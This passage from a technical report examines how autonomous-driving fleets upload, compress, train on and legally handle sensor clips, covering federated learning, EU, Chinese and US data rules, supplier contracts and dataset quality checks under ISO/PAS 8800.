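| Contents of a ten-second clip | Size | Upload time at 10 Mbit/s | Cost at $0.60 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Full HD camera, uncompressed | 1.9 GB | 25 minutes | $1.12 |
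| Eight cameras, compressed to 8 Mbit/s each | 80 MB | 64 seconds | $0.05 |
| One 64-beam lidar, uncompressed | 320 MB | 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| The same lidar, rounded to 14 bits | 20 MB | 16 seconds | $0.01 |
| The same, without road, buildings and vegetation | 1.7 MB | 1.4 seconds | $0.001 |

With compressed video from eight cameras, the fleet with 221 triggers would spend about $420,000 a day instead of $8 million. That is still about $155 million a year, mostly for false alarms, so compression doesn't remove the need for good triggers.

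The method in the last row of the table uploads the least data but is also the riskiest. A tyre lying flat in the lane is small compared with the road around it. If the labelling network classes its points as road, the software deletes them, and the clip reaches the server without the object that made it worth sending.

Ordinary compression loses information more evenly, but it still harms the detection of small objects most. Zhang and colleagues measured this with BEVFusion, a model that detects objects in three dimensions from cameras, lidar or both. They compressed each camera image with JPEG at five strengths. The mildest setting cut the images to a fifth of their size and left them looking much the same. As compression increased, BEVFusion's precision fell for every type of object, and fell furthest for pedestrians and motorcycles. To thin the lidar data, they merged all the points within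 each cube, using cubes of up to one cubic metre. This harmed the detection of traffic cones and pedestrians most.

Image compression hurt the detection of cones much less than lidar thinning did. In BEVFusion's maps of the road surface, compressing the images mainly reduced accuracy on the drivable area and pedestrian crossings, while thinning the lidar mainly reduced accuracy on lane dividers and stop lines. A carmaker with both sensors could therefore compress one sensor's data heavily and keep the other's nearly intact, depending on what it wants the clip for.

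Zhang and colleagues also looked for the settings with the highest ratio of precision to file size, which were the strongest JPEG setting and cubes of 0.75 cubic metres. That ratio is a poor guide for a data loop because it heavily rewards small files, even though a clip that no longer shows the tyre is useless at any size.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about training. It used only 81 labelled samples, and it tested a finished model on compressed data, whereas a data loop trains a model on such data. A network can learn to cope with blocky images if it is trained on them, so the performance loss could be smaller than BEVFusion's. But it could be larger if compression causes labelling errors, because the offline model that labels the clip works from the same compressed images. If that model misses a pedestrian, the driving model learns to treat that patch of road as empty. The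 driving model also runs on uncompressed camera images in the car, which differ from the images it was trained on.

Since the trigger has already found a rare scene, it makes sense to send fewer clips at better quality, at least for small objects. Doubling the bit rate of a clip from eight cameras adds only five cents at consumer prices.

### Sending less of the recording

A trigger can't fire before the event that sets it off, so the car records constantly into a ring buffer, a block of storage in which new data overwrites the oldest. When a trigger fires, the software copies the preceding seconds out of the buffer, adds the next few, and saves the result as a clip. Thirty seconds of compressed video from eight cameras takes only 240 MB to store, but sending it is expensive, and the expense depends on how much of the clip the car sends.

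Cutting a clip from ten seconds to four saves 60% of the data. For a perception model, four seconds of video of a tyre in the road are usually enough. An end-to-end model needs to learn the whole manoeuvre, from when the tyre first becomes visible to the car's return to its lane, which may take longer than four seconds. A short clip can also cut off the cause of an event. If a driver brakes for a van that pulled out eight seconds earlier, a four-second clip shows only a car braking behind a slow van.

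The car could also send fewer frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and Zhu and colleagues note that training on all of them encourages a model to memorise scenes instead of learning general patterns. They still upload the whole compressed stream and thin it out on the server, for example by keeping the frame in each interval with the most objects, because the small model in the car overlooks objects and would choose the wrong frames. They add that a filter inside the camera can drop long stretches of video when it makes a mistake. Thinning on the server reduces the training work but saves no bandwidth. Sending frames at a fixed rate, such as every fifth frame, saves bandwidth without relying on any model but loses some of the motion.

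A list of what the model detected, with positions and speeds, is far smaller than any video. A few kilobytes per second are enough to count how often cars cut in at a junction, or to train a prediction model that takes the tracks of other vehicles as its input. But the list can't be used to correct the detector, because it leaves out whatever the detector missed. If a car fails to detect a tyre on the road, nobody looking at the list on the server could tell that the tyre was there.

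Features fall between images and detections. A layer that produces 1,024 numbers, like the one in Karpathy's patent, yields about 4 KB per frame, or 1.5 MB for ten seconds of video at 36 frames a second. Engineers could retrain the network's later layers on this data, but neither they nor human labellers could look at it. Like the triggers, features become useless when a new driving model arrives.

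Features could still help the server choose which clips to receive. A car could send a few megabytes of features and upload the video only if the server requested it. The server could then reject the clips of ordinary tyres without receiving any video, but the car would need enough storage to keep each clip until the request arrived.

### Waiting for a better connection

Home broadband is faster than a mobile connection, and the carmaker doesn't pay for it. Fixed lines had an average upload speed of 59.45 Mbit/s worldwide in December 2025, TechAfrica News reported. At that speed, a 1.5 GB clip uploads in less than three and a half minutes, and nine take about half an hour.

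The owner may pay for the upload instead. On the Cybertruck Owners Club forum, an owner who posts as CyberT wrote that the broadband company Cox had twice charged $10 for exceeding a data cap. CyberT still wanted to help the fleet, but not at that price, and switched the uploads off. This is one anecdote and doesn't show how common the problem is. If it is common, it skews the data, because the cars that hit a cap are the ones that upload most. A fleet that depends on Wi-Fi would also collect less data from people who live in flats and park on the street, out of range of their routers.

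Robotaxis avoid most of this because they return to a depot. Zhang and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle with 29 cameras and 4 lidars. If each camera produced 8 Mbit/s and each lidar 277 Mbit/s, the rate Fezeu and colleagues give for an uncompressed 64-beam sensor, the vehicle would record about 1.3 Gbit/s, or 6.6 terabytes in eleven hours of driving. Sending that over a 10 Mbit/s uplink would take two months, but a 10 Gbit/s cable could transfer it in about an hour and a half, which fits into a charging stop. The depot would still have to store the recordings or move them on, and forty vehicles a day would bring in 265 terabytes, so even an operator that owns its depots has to throw most of its data away.

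Some clips, such as the recording of a collision, are worth sending before the car gets home. Usually, each trigger has a priority, and the clips wait in a queue. The software sends urgent clips over the mobile network at once, holds others for Wi-Fi, and deletes the least important ones when storage runs out.

*Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data* is a patent by Niu and Gaikaiwari belonging to Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. It claims a system in which the operator sends a vehicle triggers and priorities for transmission. If the priorities pass a threshold, the system instructs the vehicle to "cease navigation to process the AV [autonomous vehicle] data" and then transmits the data in order of priority.

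Stopping would free the vehicle's computer to compress and package the data, and would avoid the upload interruptions that occur when a moving vehicle switches mobile cells. But it also takes a taxi out of service, and a stationary robotaxi can block traffic unless it finds a suitable place to wait. The patent doesn't show that Cruise ever used the method. The method would make no sense in a customer's car, because stopping to upload would delay the driver.

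### Training in the car

Federated learning leaves the clips where they are and moves the training into the cars. The standard method is federated averaging. A server starts with a model whose weights are w_t and repeats a cycle of four steps, known as a round:

1. The server sends w_t to K cars.
2. Each car k trains the model on its own n_k examples, usually for several passes, and ends up with new weights w_k.
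3. Each car sends w_k back.
4. The server averages the results, giving more influence to cars with more data:

w_{t+1} = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k, summed over the K cars, where n is the total number of examples.

Suppose one car has 300 examples and another has 100, and a particular weight has become 0.20 in the first car and 0.60 in the second. The new value is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30.

If each car took a single training step on all its data, averaging the cars' models would give exactly the same result as one step on the pooled data, so federated learning would produce the same model as uploading everything. But training takes many thousands of steps, and exchanging the whole model after each one would require far more traffic than uploading the clips. Each car therefore takes many steps before sending back its model. The models drift apart in the meantime, and their average may be poor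 even if each one is good.

*FIRMA* (2026) gives the traffic per round as 2Np for N participants and a model with p parameters, because each participant downloads the full model and uploads it again. The small detector in AdaptAV is 27.6 MB, which takes 22 seconds to upload at 10 Mbit/s. The larger one, which Zhu and colleagues run only on the server, is 162 MB and would take just over two minutes. An end-to-end model with 100 million parameters, at four bytes each, would be 400 MB.

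| Model | Upload per car, one round | Upload per car, five rounds | Equivalent in compressed eight-camera clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector | 27.6 MB | 138 MB | 2 |
| Larger detector | 162 MB | 810 MB | 10 |
| 100-million-parameter model | 400 MB | 2 GB | 25 |

The traffic in federated learning depends on the size of the model and the number of rounds, but not on how much data each car trains on. Federated learning therefore saves bandwidth when each car holds a lot of useful data, and wastes it when triggers have already narrowed the data to a clip or two, as they usually have in a driving fleet. Rounding the weights more coarsely would reduce the traffic, as would sending only some of the layers. Some of the methods compared in *FIRMA* send only some layers and keep the final ones private to each participant. A carmaker using such a method would have a slightly different driving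 model in every car, and would have to test them all.

Very small models give the largest savings in data sent. *Geo-ORBIT* (2025) used federated learning to map lanes from roadside cameras. Each camera exchanged about 0.9 KB per round, over 99% less than the 0.35 to 4.3 MB needed to send the raw tracks of passing vehicles. But the cameras were fixed and the model shared only a short list of numbers, so the result is weak evidence of what a network with millions of weights would save in a moving vehicle.

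The driving experiment closest to a carmaker's problem is *FedE2E* (2026). It trains end-to-end models separately on several participants, then merges them in one step by transferring their knowledge into a single model. Ordinary federated averaging can then refine the result. The evaluation is closed-loop, meaning that the model drives in a simulator and its steering affects what happens next. After five rounds, *FedE2E* reached a driving score of 60.35. Federated averaging alone scored 58.54, and FedDF, an older method that also merges models by transferring their knowledge, scored 58.77. With three rounds, *FedE2E* already scored 59.58.

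Needing three rounds instead of five matters more than the gain of less than two points, because it would save 800 MB of uploads per car for the 100-million-parameter model. But comparing federated methods doesn't show how much a carmaker would lose by using federated training instead of pooling its clips.

### What holds federated learning back

A car has no labels for its own recordings, and the offline models that could supply them are too slow to run while driving. On the automotive computer that Zhu and colleagues used, the small detector takes 5 milliseconds per image and the large one takes 130. A parked car would need about 47 seconds to run the large detector on a ten-second clip from one camera recording 36 frames a second. But that detector is modest by current standards, and the models carmakers would want for labelling need far more memory.

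End-to-end models avoid part of this problem because they learn from what the driver did, which the car records. But some drivers run amber lights and cut corners, and nobody can remove those examples if the clips never leave the car. Without the clips, engineers also can't look at the scene when the retrained model does something strange, which is a serious problem for a company that has to explain a failure to a regulator.

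Cars also have very different data. Researchers call such data "non-IID", meaning that the examples don't all come from the same distribution. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Pothole Detection via Onboard Event Screening and Federated Temporal Segmentation* (2026) gives a simple case: some vehicles drive over many potholes, and others meet mostly manhole covers and speed bumps. Each car's training pulls the shared model towards its own roads. One common remedy, FedProx, adds a penalty to the training in each car. Car k minimises

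F_k(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − w_t‖²,

where F_k is the error on its own data and μ controls how strongly the penalty holds the car's weights near the shared model's. A large μ stops the models drifting apart, but it also limits what any car can teach the others.

Experiments tend to use a mild version of the problem. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) split KITTI, a public set of 7,481 labelled street images, among five participants and removed a different type of object from each share, such as pedestrians from one and cyclists from another. Each type therefore remained in four of the five shares.

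Rare events are spread far more unevenly across cars. In the example fleet, a car meets a tyre in its lane once per 100,000 km, or about once every seven years. If 1,000 randomly chosen cars trained on a day's driving, the chance that any of them had met a tyre would be less than even. If one had, averaging the cars' updates would dilute its contribution about a thousandfold. A server that receives the clips can gather 400 tyres in a day and train the model on them as many times as needed. The carmaker could train only on cars whose tyre trigger had fired, but each would have one clip to train on and would still need older data for replay.

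The strongest objection to federated learning for driving is that it is less suited to the rare failures that carmakers most want to fix. It works better for things that every car meets often and in slightly different forms, such as road surfaces, lane markings and the habits of individual drivers.

Computing power is also a limit. Training needs much more memory and energy than running the model, and it has to happen when the car is parked, preferably plugged in. The participating cars must also have models of the same shape, or the server can't average their weights. A carmaker with six variants of its model would have to run six separate federations or use a method that merges models by transferring knowledge.

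Privacy is the usual argument for this method, but it protects privacy only partly. Because a model update depends on the data that produced it, an attacker who has both the shared model and one car's update can search for an image that would have produced the same update, and sometimes recovers a recognisable picture. This works best when the car trained on only a few images. Carmakers could add random noise to the updates, which reduces the model's accuracy, or encrypt them so that the server can read only their sum, which makes it harder to spot a car that sends a deliberately harmful update.

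No carmaker or robotaxi operator has publicly described a production driving system that learns through federated learning. Tesla and Waymo both collect recordings on servers and train on those. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026), a survey of cars whose functions depend mainly on software, lists federated learning among emerging trends and future research directions.

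A version that runs between data centres looks more practical. A carmaker could upload clips from each country to a server in that country, train there, and average the resulting models. Each server would have offline models for labelling, plenty of computing power and a large, varied set of scenes, and engineers could inspect the clips. This wouldn't save bandwidth from the car, since every clip would still have to be uploaded. A carmaker would do it because the recordings couldn't legally leave the country.

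## Legal and contractual limits on using the data

Privacy law, security rules and contracts all restrict what a carmaker may do with the clips it holds, and can bar it from training on some of them. Street video shows passers-by and number plates, and its location tags can reveal where a driver lives or what is inside a military site. The rules in the EU, China and the United States differ so much that few carmakers could pool all their recordings in one place.

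### Street video as personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person whom somebody could identify. That includes images of faces, and also of number plates, because the authorities can trace a plate to the car's keeper. The GDPR applies even if the carmaker only wants to know where a pedestrian was standing. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Ryneš that the GDPR's predecessor applied to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street.

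Every use of personal data needs a legal ground. Carmakers can't get consent from passers-by, so they mostly rely on "legitimate interest". To use this ground, a company must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that the interests of the people filmed don't outweigh its own. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023), which covers Tesla's own test cars, gives this ground for developing and training its driver-assistance algorithms. The notice also cites Tesla's legal duty to build safe products and the public interest in safer roads.

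The balance depends on the clip. A ten-second clip of a tyre on a motorway is easy to defend, while a recording from outside a clinic, kept for years with its time and location, is much harder to defend. People also have a right to object, but a pedestrian rarely knows which car filmed them. Tesla says such rights may be "limited" because it doesn't collect the recordings in a way that identifies individuals.

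For customers' cars, the EU's ePrivacy Directive also applies. It generally requires consent before a company reads information stored on a user's device, unless the user has asked for a service that needs it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats a connected car as such a device in its 2021 guidelines. A carmaker therefore normally needs the user's consent to fetch a clip for training, as well as a legal basis for using the images of everyone in it.

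The same guidelines do not cover the filming of public places, which the Board considered a matter for national law. National authorities have since dealt with some cases. In 2022 the authority in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a camera car that was collecting data for a driver-assistance system. Austrian police had stopped the car near Salzburg in 2019. It had no signs about the cameras, and Volkswagen had neither signed a data-processing contract with the firm driving it nor assessed the privacy risks beforehand. The authority did not object to the research drives themselves, because they served road safety. The case suggests that a carmaker can film streets for training if it notifies the public, has the required contracts and assesses the risks first, though putting a sign on one test car is far simpler than notifying everyone who passes a million private cars.

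The Dutch data protection authority investigated Tesla's Sentry Mode, which films around a parked car to deter thieves. It closed the case in 2023 after Tesla made the settings less intrusive, and it held the car's owner responsible for the footage. That reasoning would do little to protect a carmaker that collects clips for training, because the carmaker decides what the recordings are for.

EU lawmakers are negotiating a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The member states' text would amend the GDPR to say that companies may develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent (KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026)). People would keep their right to object, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training,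 weniger Datenschutz*. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have helped carmakers argue that a number plate isn't personal data in their hands. The member states rejected that, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations start after that. Carmakers would mainly gain certainty about a legal ground they already use. The consent rule for data stored on devices would remain, and the new exceptions that Rudl lists, such as measuring a website's audience or keeping a device secure, don't obviously cover training a driving model.

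### What blurring costs

Software can find and blur faces and number plates, which makes the balance easier to defend. A blurred clip isn't necessarily anonymous, though, because clothing, gait or a regular route can still identify someone. The software also misses some faces. If each of the 40,400 daily clips in the earlier example showed one recognisable face, software that caught 99% of them would leave about 400 unblurred each day.

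Blurring faces does little harm to general image recognition. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, obscured the faces in a standard collection of over a million photographs and trained a range of networks on the altered images. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and the networks were as good a starting point for other tasks, including object detection, as networks trained on the original photographs.

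Anonymization can affect driving data more than other image data because people matter more in it. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) ran tests on datasets that included the street images of Cityscapes and BDD100K. Blurring or blacking out whole bodies substantially reduced the performance of models trained on the images. Replacing bodies with artificial ones reduced it less, and replacing only faces with realistic artificial ones reduced it very little.

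So a carmaker can probably hide pedestrians' faces without doing much harm to pedestrian detection. These experiments didn't test the harder case of predicting what pedestrians will do. A driver looks at a pedestrian's eyes to judge whether the pedestrian has seen the car, and blurring the face removes that cue. Retouched clips, like compressed ones, also differ from the images the model receives on the road.

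If the car blurs faces before upload, the faces it detects never leave the vehicle in recognisable form, but its small on-board detector misses more faces than a server would. If the server does the blurring, the carmaker has already collected personal data and needs a legal basis for doing so.

### What owners can claim under the Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of connected products, including cars, obtain the data those products generate and pass it to a company of their choice. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new products so that users can access this data easily and, where feasible, directly.

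Raw sensor data falls under the Act. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) lists images and point clouds straight from cameras and lidar, and radar signals from before any object detection. It excludes information that a company has derived through complex processing, such as detected objects and predicted paths. Applied to a data loop, the distinction looks like this:

| Data | Can the owner claim it? |
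|---|---|
| Raw clips that the car has sent to the carmaker | Yes |
| Speed, location and steering angle | Yes, if the carmaker has them or can easily get them |
| Detected objects and predicted paths | No |
| Video that the car processes and immediately deletes | No |
| A clip stored in the car, waiting for Wi-Fi | Depends on the effort of retrieving it |
| Trigger scores, features and labels | Probably not, since they are derived |

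The fifth row could cause the most argument. A carmaker can't refuse simply because it has chosen not to collect the data. The European Commission's guidance also covers data that the company could obtain "without disproportionate effort", which depends partly on technical complexity and cost. Sending ten seconds of compressed video from eight cameras costs about five cents at consumer prices, so cost is a weak reason to refuse one clip but becomes a strong one if the request is for everything the cameras capture. The guidance isn't binding, and the Court of Justice may read the Act differently.

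The GDPR also applies when an owner asks for street video, because the video shows other people. The Data Act doesn't override those people's rights, so the owner or the receiving company needs its own legal ground under the GDPR. The recipient also may not use the data to develop a competing product. A firm that maps potholes could ask drivers for their clips, but a rival carmaker that trained its driving model on them would probably break the Data Act.

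Under the Act, the carmaker also needs a contract with the user to use even non-personal data from the car. It therefore needs one to train on a clip even if every face has been removed. Carmakers usually put the permission in the terms that buyers accept, and those terms must also cover passing recordings to suppliers.

It is hard to tell how much the Act has changed in practice. FIGIEFA's *One year of the Data Act* (2026), an event notice from the federation of independent parts distributors, reports that the data marketplace CARUSO checked how more than 25 vehicle manufacturers apply the Act against 12 practical uses of car data. The Digital Omnibus would also amend the Data Act.

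### China's export rules

China restricts street video mainly for national security. Provisions in force since October 2021 require companies to store "important data" from cars inside the country, and to anonymise people filmed outside the car if the recording leaves the vehicle without their consent. In February 2026 eight government bodies published guidelines on exporting car data. The guidelines list 27 categories and 51 types of data that could count as important, according to *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* (Cheng, 2026).

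China's export guidelines cover training data for driving models. According to Huld's *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, recordings of pedals, gears and steering combined with images and radar count as important data if they show sensitive places, such as military zones or government offices at county level and above, or would let somebody identify them. They also count if they reveal 30 days or more of traffic or pedestrian flow across a prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains a large city. A fleet's whole collection would almost certainly count as important data, though a single clip of a tyre on a motorway might not.

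A company must pass a government security assessment before exporting important data from China. Images and point clouds that amount to survey data need separate approval before that, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. Access from abroad also counts as export, even if the recordings stay on a server in China. The company must keep logs of its transfers for at least three years.

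The exemptions do little for a data loop. A company can export the source code of a software update for a recall if it has filed the code with the regulator, but this exemption doesn't cover the clips that exposed the defect. A more useful exemption covers foreign recordings that a company sends to China for processing and then exports, provided that it adds no Chinese personal or important data. Chinese law would therefore allow a European carmaker to have a Chinese firm label its European clips.

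A carmaker might not be able to avoid an assessment by exporting something other than video. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists algorithms and "feature data" alongside training data among the things companies have to check. Sending features, or the model updates that federated learning would exchange between countries, might therefore need an assessment too.

*Tesla changes its China data policy after government scrutiny* (Barrett, 2021) reports that Tesla set up a data centre in China in 2021 and promised to store there all the data from cars sold on the mainland. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Tesla could not train on its Chinese video because China would not let it leave the country and the US government would not let Tesla train in China. Tesla used public internet videos of Chinese streets instead.

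In February 2026 Tesla confirmed that it was running an AI training centre in China. Its vice-president Grace Tao said the centre had enough computing power to develop assisted driving but gave no figures, according to Electrek. She also said the data "does not need to leave the country" (Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*).

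Local training did not bring quick approval. In August, Tesla's list of 12 markets where customers can subscribe to its supervised system still did not include China (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China*). On 4 December, Tesla announced an upgrade to Tesla Assisted Driving, its separate Chinese product, for some models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*).

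Other foreign carmakers use Chinese partners. BMW and Mercedes-Benz work with the driving-software company Momenta, and Volkswagen has a joint venture with the chip and software firm Horizon Robotics. A Chinese partner can collect and label data and train models on it without exporting it, but the carmaker then learns less from its own cars.

Sending car data from the EU to China is also restricted. Geopolitechs gives the example of battery data linked to a car's identification number, which can be personal data under the GDPR, in which case it can't go to a research centre in China without the proper procedures. China and the EU have agreed to set up a working group on car data.

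### Constraints in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and filming a public street is usually legal. Federal regulators have focused on data about drivers. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, accused General Motors of recording drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and selling data on their driving, which insurers could use to set prices. The FTC's order, final since January 2026, bars GM from giving location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with some exceptions.

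The order binds only GM and doesn't forbid training on customers' recordings. But it gives other carmakers a reason to ask for consent to training separately from consent to other uses, because drivers who fear a higher insurance bill may refuse a combined request. That fear is reasonable, since researchers at Northeastern University monitored 21 recent cars and 30 companion apps and found that 28 of the apps contacted at least one outside advertising or analytics company (Walford (2026), in *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars*). Much of the traffic was encrypted, so the study is better evidence of where data went than of what it contained.

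Security rules affect who can build the model. A US Commerce Department rule bans the sale of cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, which is already on sale, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows for model year 2030. The rule defines automated driving as Level 3 and above, where the system rather than the driver monitors the road. A Chinese supplier's Level 2 model can therefore fall outside the automated-driving ban, but the connectivity restrictions still apply to the unit that uploads its clips.

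A Justice Department programme, in force since April 2025, restricts bulk transfers of sensitive American data to China, Russia and four other countries. Precise location data counts as bulk if it covers more than 1,000 devices in a year. A carmaker that sent location-tagged clips from 2,000 American cars to a labelling firm in China would first have to meet federal security requirements, and selling the clips there would be illegal. This makes the Chinese exemption for foreign recordings much less useful for recordings made in America.

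### Carmaker and supplier

Many carmakers buy the camera and the perception model together from a supplier. The two companies then need each other to run the data loop, because the carmaker has the contract with the car's owner and usually runs the connection to the car, while the supplier knows how to read the recordings and retrain the model.

The GDPR requires carmakers and their suppliers to define their roles. A supplier that labels clips only on the carmaker's instructions is a "processor" and needs a contract that sets out its task. Volkswagen's case lacked this contract, among other things. A supplier that also uses the clips to improve a product it sells to other carmakers is pursuing its own purpose, so it needs its own legal ground and has its own duties to the people filmed.

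A supplier wants to train one model on recordings from all its customers, because more varied data improves the model for everyone. But a carmaker that paid to upload the recordings and persuaded car owners to consent may not want to improve a rival's car. Besides settling who owns the clips, the contract has to cover the labels, the triggers and the trained weights, and specify what happens when the partnership ends. The supplier can then delete the clips, but it can't easily remove what the model learned from them.

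Mobileye, which makes cameras and driver-assistance chips for many brands, found a compromise for maps. Cars from BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen were among the first to send it short summaries of lane markings and landmarks, about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, which it combines into a shared map. Each carmaker shares little data and gets a map it couldn't make alone. Like any list of detections, though, the summaries can't help fix the detector's errors.

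Mobileye's partnership with Tesla ended badly in 2016. Tesla said Mobileye had tried to make it stop developing its own vision system and withdrew when Tesla refused. Mobileye said it withdrew over safety concerns. Tesla then built the model itself, so there was no longer a question of who could train on its recordings.

Data contracts are hard to write even when both sides want a deal. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed people in the Swedish car industry about ordering data and labels. Carmakers and suppliers struggled to specify what they needed because they lacked good measures of data quality and a clear definition of a good label, and because their business relationships didn't suit the task. The study is more about specifications than ownership, but a supplier can hardly promise a better model in return for recordings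 if nobody can specify which recordings would be good enough.

The Data Act gives the weaker party some protection, since a company can't enforce unfair terms on data access and use that it has imposed on another. Suppliers also have an interest in owners' right to pass on data, and their European association, CLEPA, welcomed the Commission's guidance in *Guidance on vehicle data brings fair competition closer*. A supplier could in principle ask owners for raw clips that the carmaker won't share, but it would have to persuade each owner and could not use the clips to develop a competing car.

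## Checking and labelling the data that arrives

A clip that the carmaker may lawfully use can still be useless for training or harm the driving model. Software checks each clip as it arrives, and engineers check the collection as a whole. A model then labels most of the clips, and people check some of the labels.

### Checks on a single clip

The server first runs the checks that need the least computation. The car sends each clip with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and the server repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the file was damaged on the way. If a stored clip has the same checksum, the new one is an exact copy. To find near-copies, such as two pictures taken a second apart in a traffic jam, the server uses a perceptual hash, a number that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. The server also reads the software version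 from the metadata, so engineers can set aside every clip from a faulty release, such as one that dropped camera frames.

Time stamps cause more trouble. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) describes three cameras and two lidars beside a road, synchronised by a hardware signal. The best match with the lidar still required delays of 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds for the left, middle and right cameras. A car at 50 km/h moves between 0.4 and 0.9 metres during those delays. A spinning lidar sweeps past each camera's view at a different moment, which would explain why the delays differ.

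The researchers found these delays by projecting the lidar points into the camera image and measuring what share of a road user's points fell inside its outline. A carmaker can run the same test on its clips. If the points miss a parked lorry while the car is also standing still, timing can't be the cause, and the calibration (the record of where each sensor sits and which way it points) is probably wrong. If the points miss only when something moves, the time stamps are more likely to be wrong.

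Aligning camera pictures with lidar scans in time matters a lot. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded by several vehicles at once, 39% of objects overlapped well enough to count when pictures and scans were matched by time stamp alone. Matching each object separately, by the average time of its own lidar points, raised that to 59%. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), delaying the lidar by a single frame cut the precision of already trained detection models by up to 88.5%.

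Engineers can correct a constant delay, but they usually have to discard a clip with missing frames. Dark or blurred pictures are harder to judge. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) combined several measures of data quality in a steel plant into one score and set a minimum for training data. Together with automatic detection of changes in the process, this improved the model's performance by 12%. In driving, a single score could exclude clips the model needs, because those recorded at night, in rain or through a dirty lens would score badly.

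### Checks on the whole set

ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data for machine learning, defines data quality by whether the data meet an organisation's needs in a specific context. A dataset that is excellent for motorways can therefore be poor for city streets. *From Big Data to Fast Data* starts from more than 38 quality characteristics in the literature and keeps four that the choice of clips can influence:

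- Relevance is how well the data suit the task. Clips of tyres on a workshop floor have little relevance to driving.
- Balance is how evenly the data cover different kinds of object or condition, such as day and night.
- Diversity is how much the samples differ from one another.
- Similarity is how closely individual samples resemble each other, and it should be low.

Balancing a dataset does not always make it more varied. Suppose it has 1,000 clips of tyres by day and 50 by night. Including each night clip 20 times balances the numbers, but the model still sees only 50 different night clips, and the copies raise the similarity between clips. The remedy is to send the cars a trigger that collects more clips of tyres at night.

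Each characteristic of the data can be measured in several ways. The Vendi score, for example, estimates how many truly different items a set contains, so 1,000 identical clips would score 1. The Fast Data paper does not establish which measures best predict a better model, so a carmaker has to find out by retraining.

### Tracing a model to its data

If engineers discover that one batch of cars had a badly calibrated camera, they need to know which models they trained on those cars' clips. They face the same question when a pedestrian objects to the use of a recording, or when a new model starts braking for shadows.

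For each trained model, a version record lists the clips by checksum, the version of every label, the calibration, the code that processed the data and the training settings. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, recommends tracking intermediate results as well, and warns that one change in the processing can force a series of corrections in later steps. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams log their experiments well but keep poor records of where the data came from.

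When a label is corrected in *DriveFoundry*, Xiaomi's training method, the new label replaces the old one, and replay leaves the old one out so that the model doesn't relearn the error. A carmaker should still archive the old labels, because without them it can't reconstruct what an earlier model learned. If it has to delete a clip for privacy reasons, it can no longer reproduce the model exactly, but it can at least record which clip is gone.

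### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The main specification for such data is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers safety-related AI systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It defines a separate life cycle for datasets, consisting of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification confirms that the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation confirms that it suits its intended use.

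Nine properties guide the data requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A dataset is incomplete if it has no night scenes but the car is meant to drive at night. Training and test sets are not independent if consecutive frames of one video are split between them.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, turns such properties into pass-or-fail checks. One requirement is for at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 labelled fails because 1,500 were missed in labelling. Another check accepts pedestrians who are up to 70% hidden and rejects one who is 70.1% hidden. That check can prove that the dataset follows the rule but not that the rule is sensible, since a pedestrian three-quarters hidden behind a van may be the one the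 car most needs to notice.

According to the Fast Data paper, the specification also lists three ways a dataset can become unsuitable. The first is that it ages as traffic changes. A model trained on data from before electric scooters became common learns little about them.

Reusing data on a different vehicle can also cause problems. A roof-mounted camera sees the road from a higher angle than one behind the windscreen, and a lidar with fewer beams captures objects in less detail. Labels may not transfer either. One expert interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) had worked with a list of object types that contained no trams because it came from the United States.

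The last warning is about bias, which means a dataset lacks variety or over-represents some situations. Another of these experts said that most datasets capture sunny conditions, so models struggle in rain or at night.

### How triggers distort the picture

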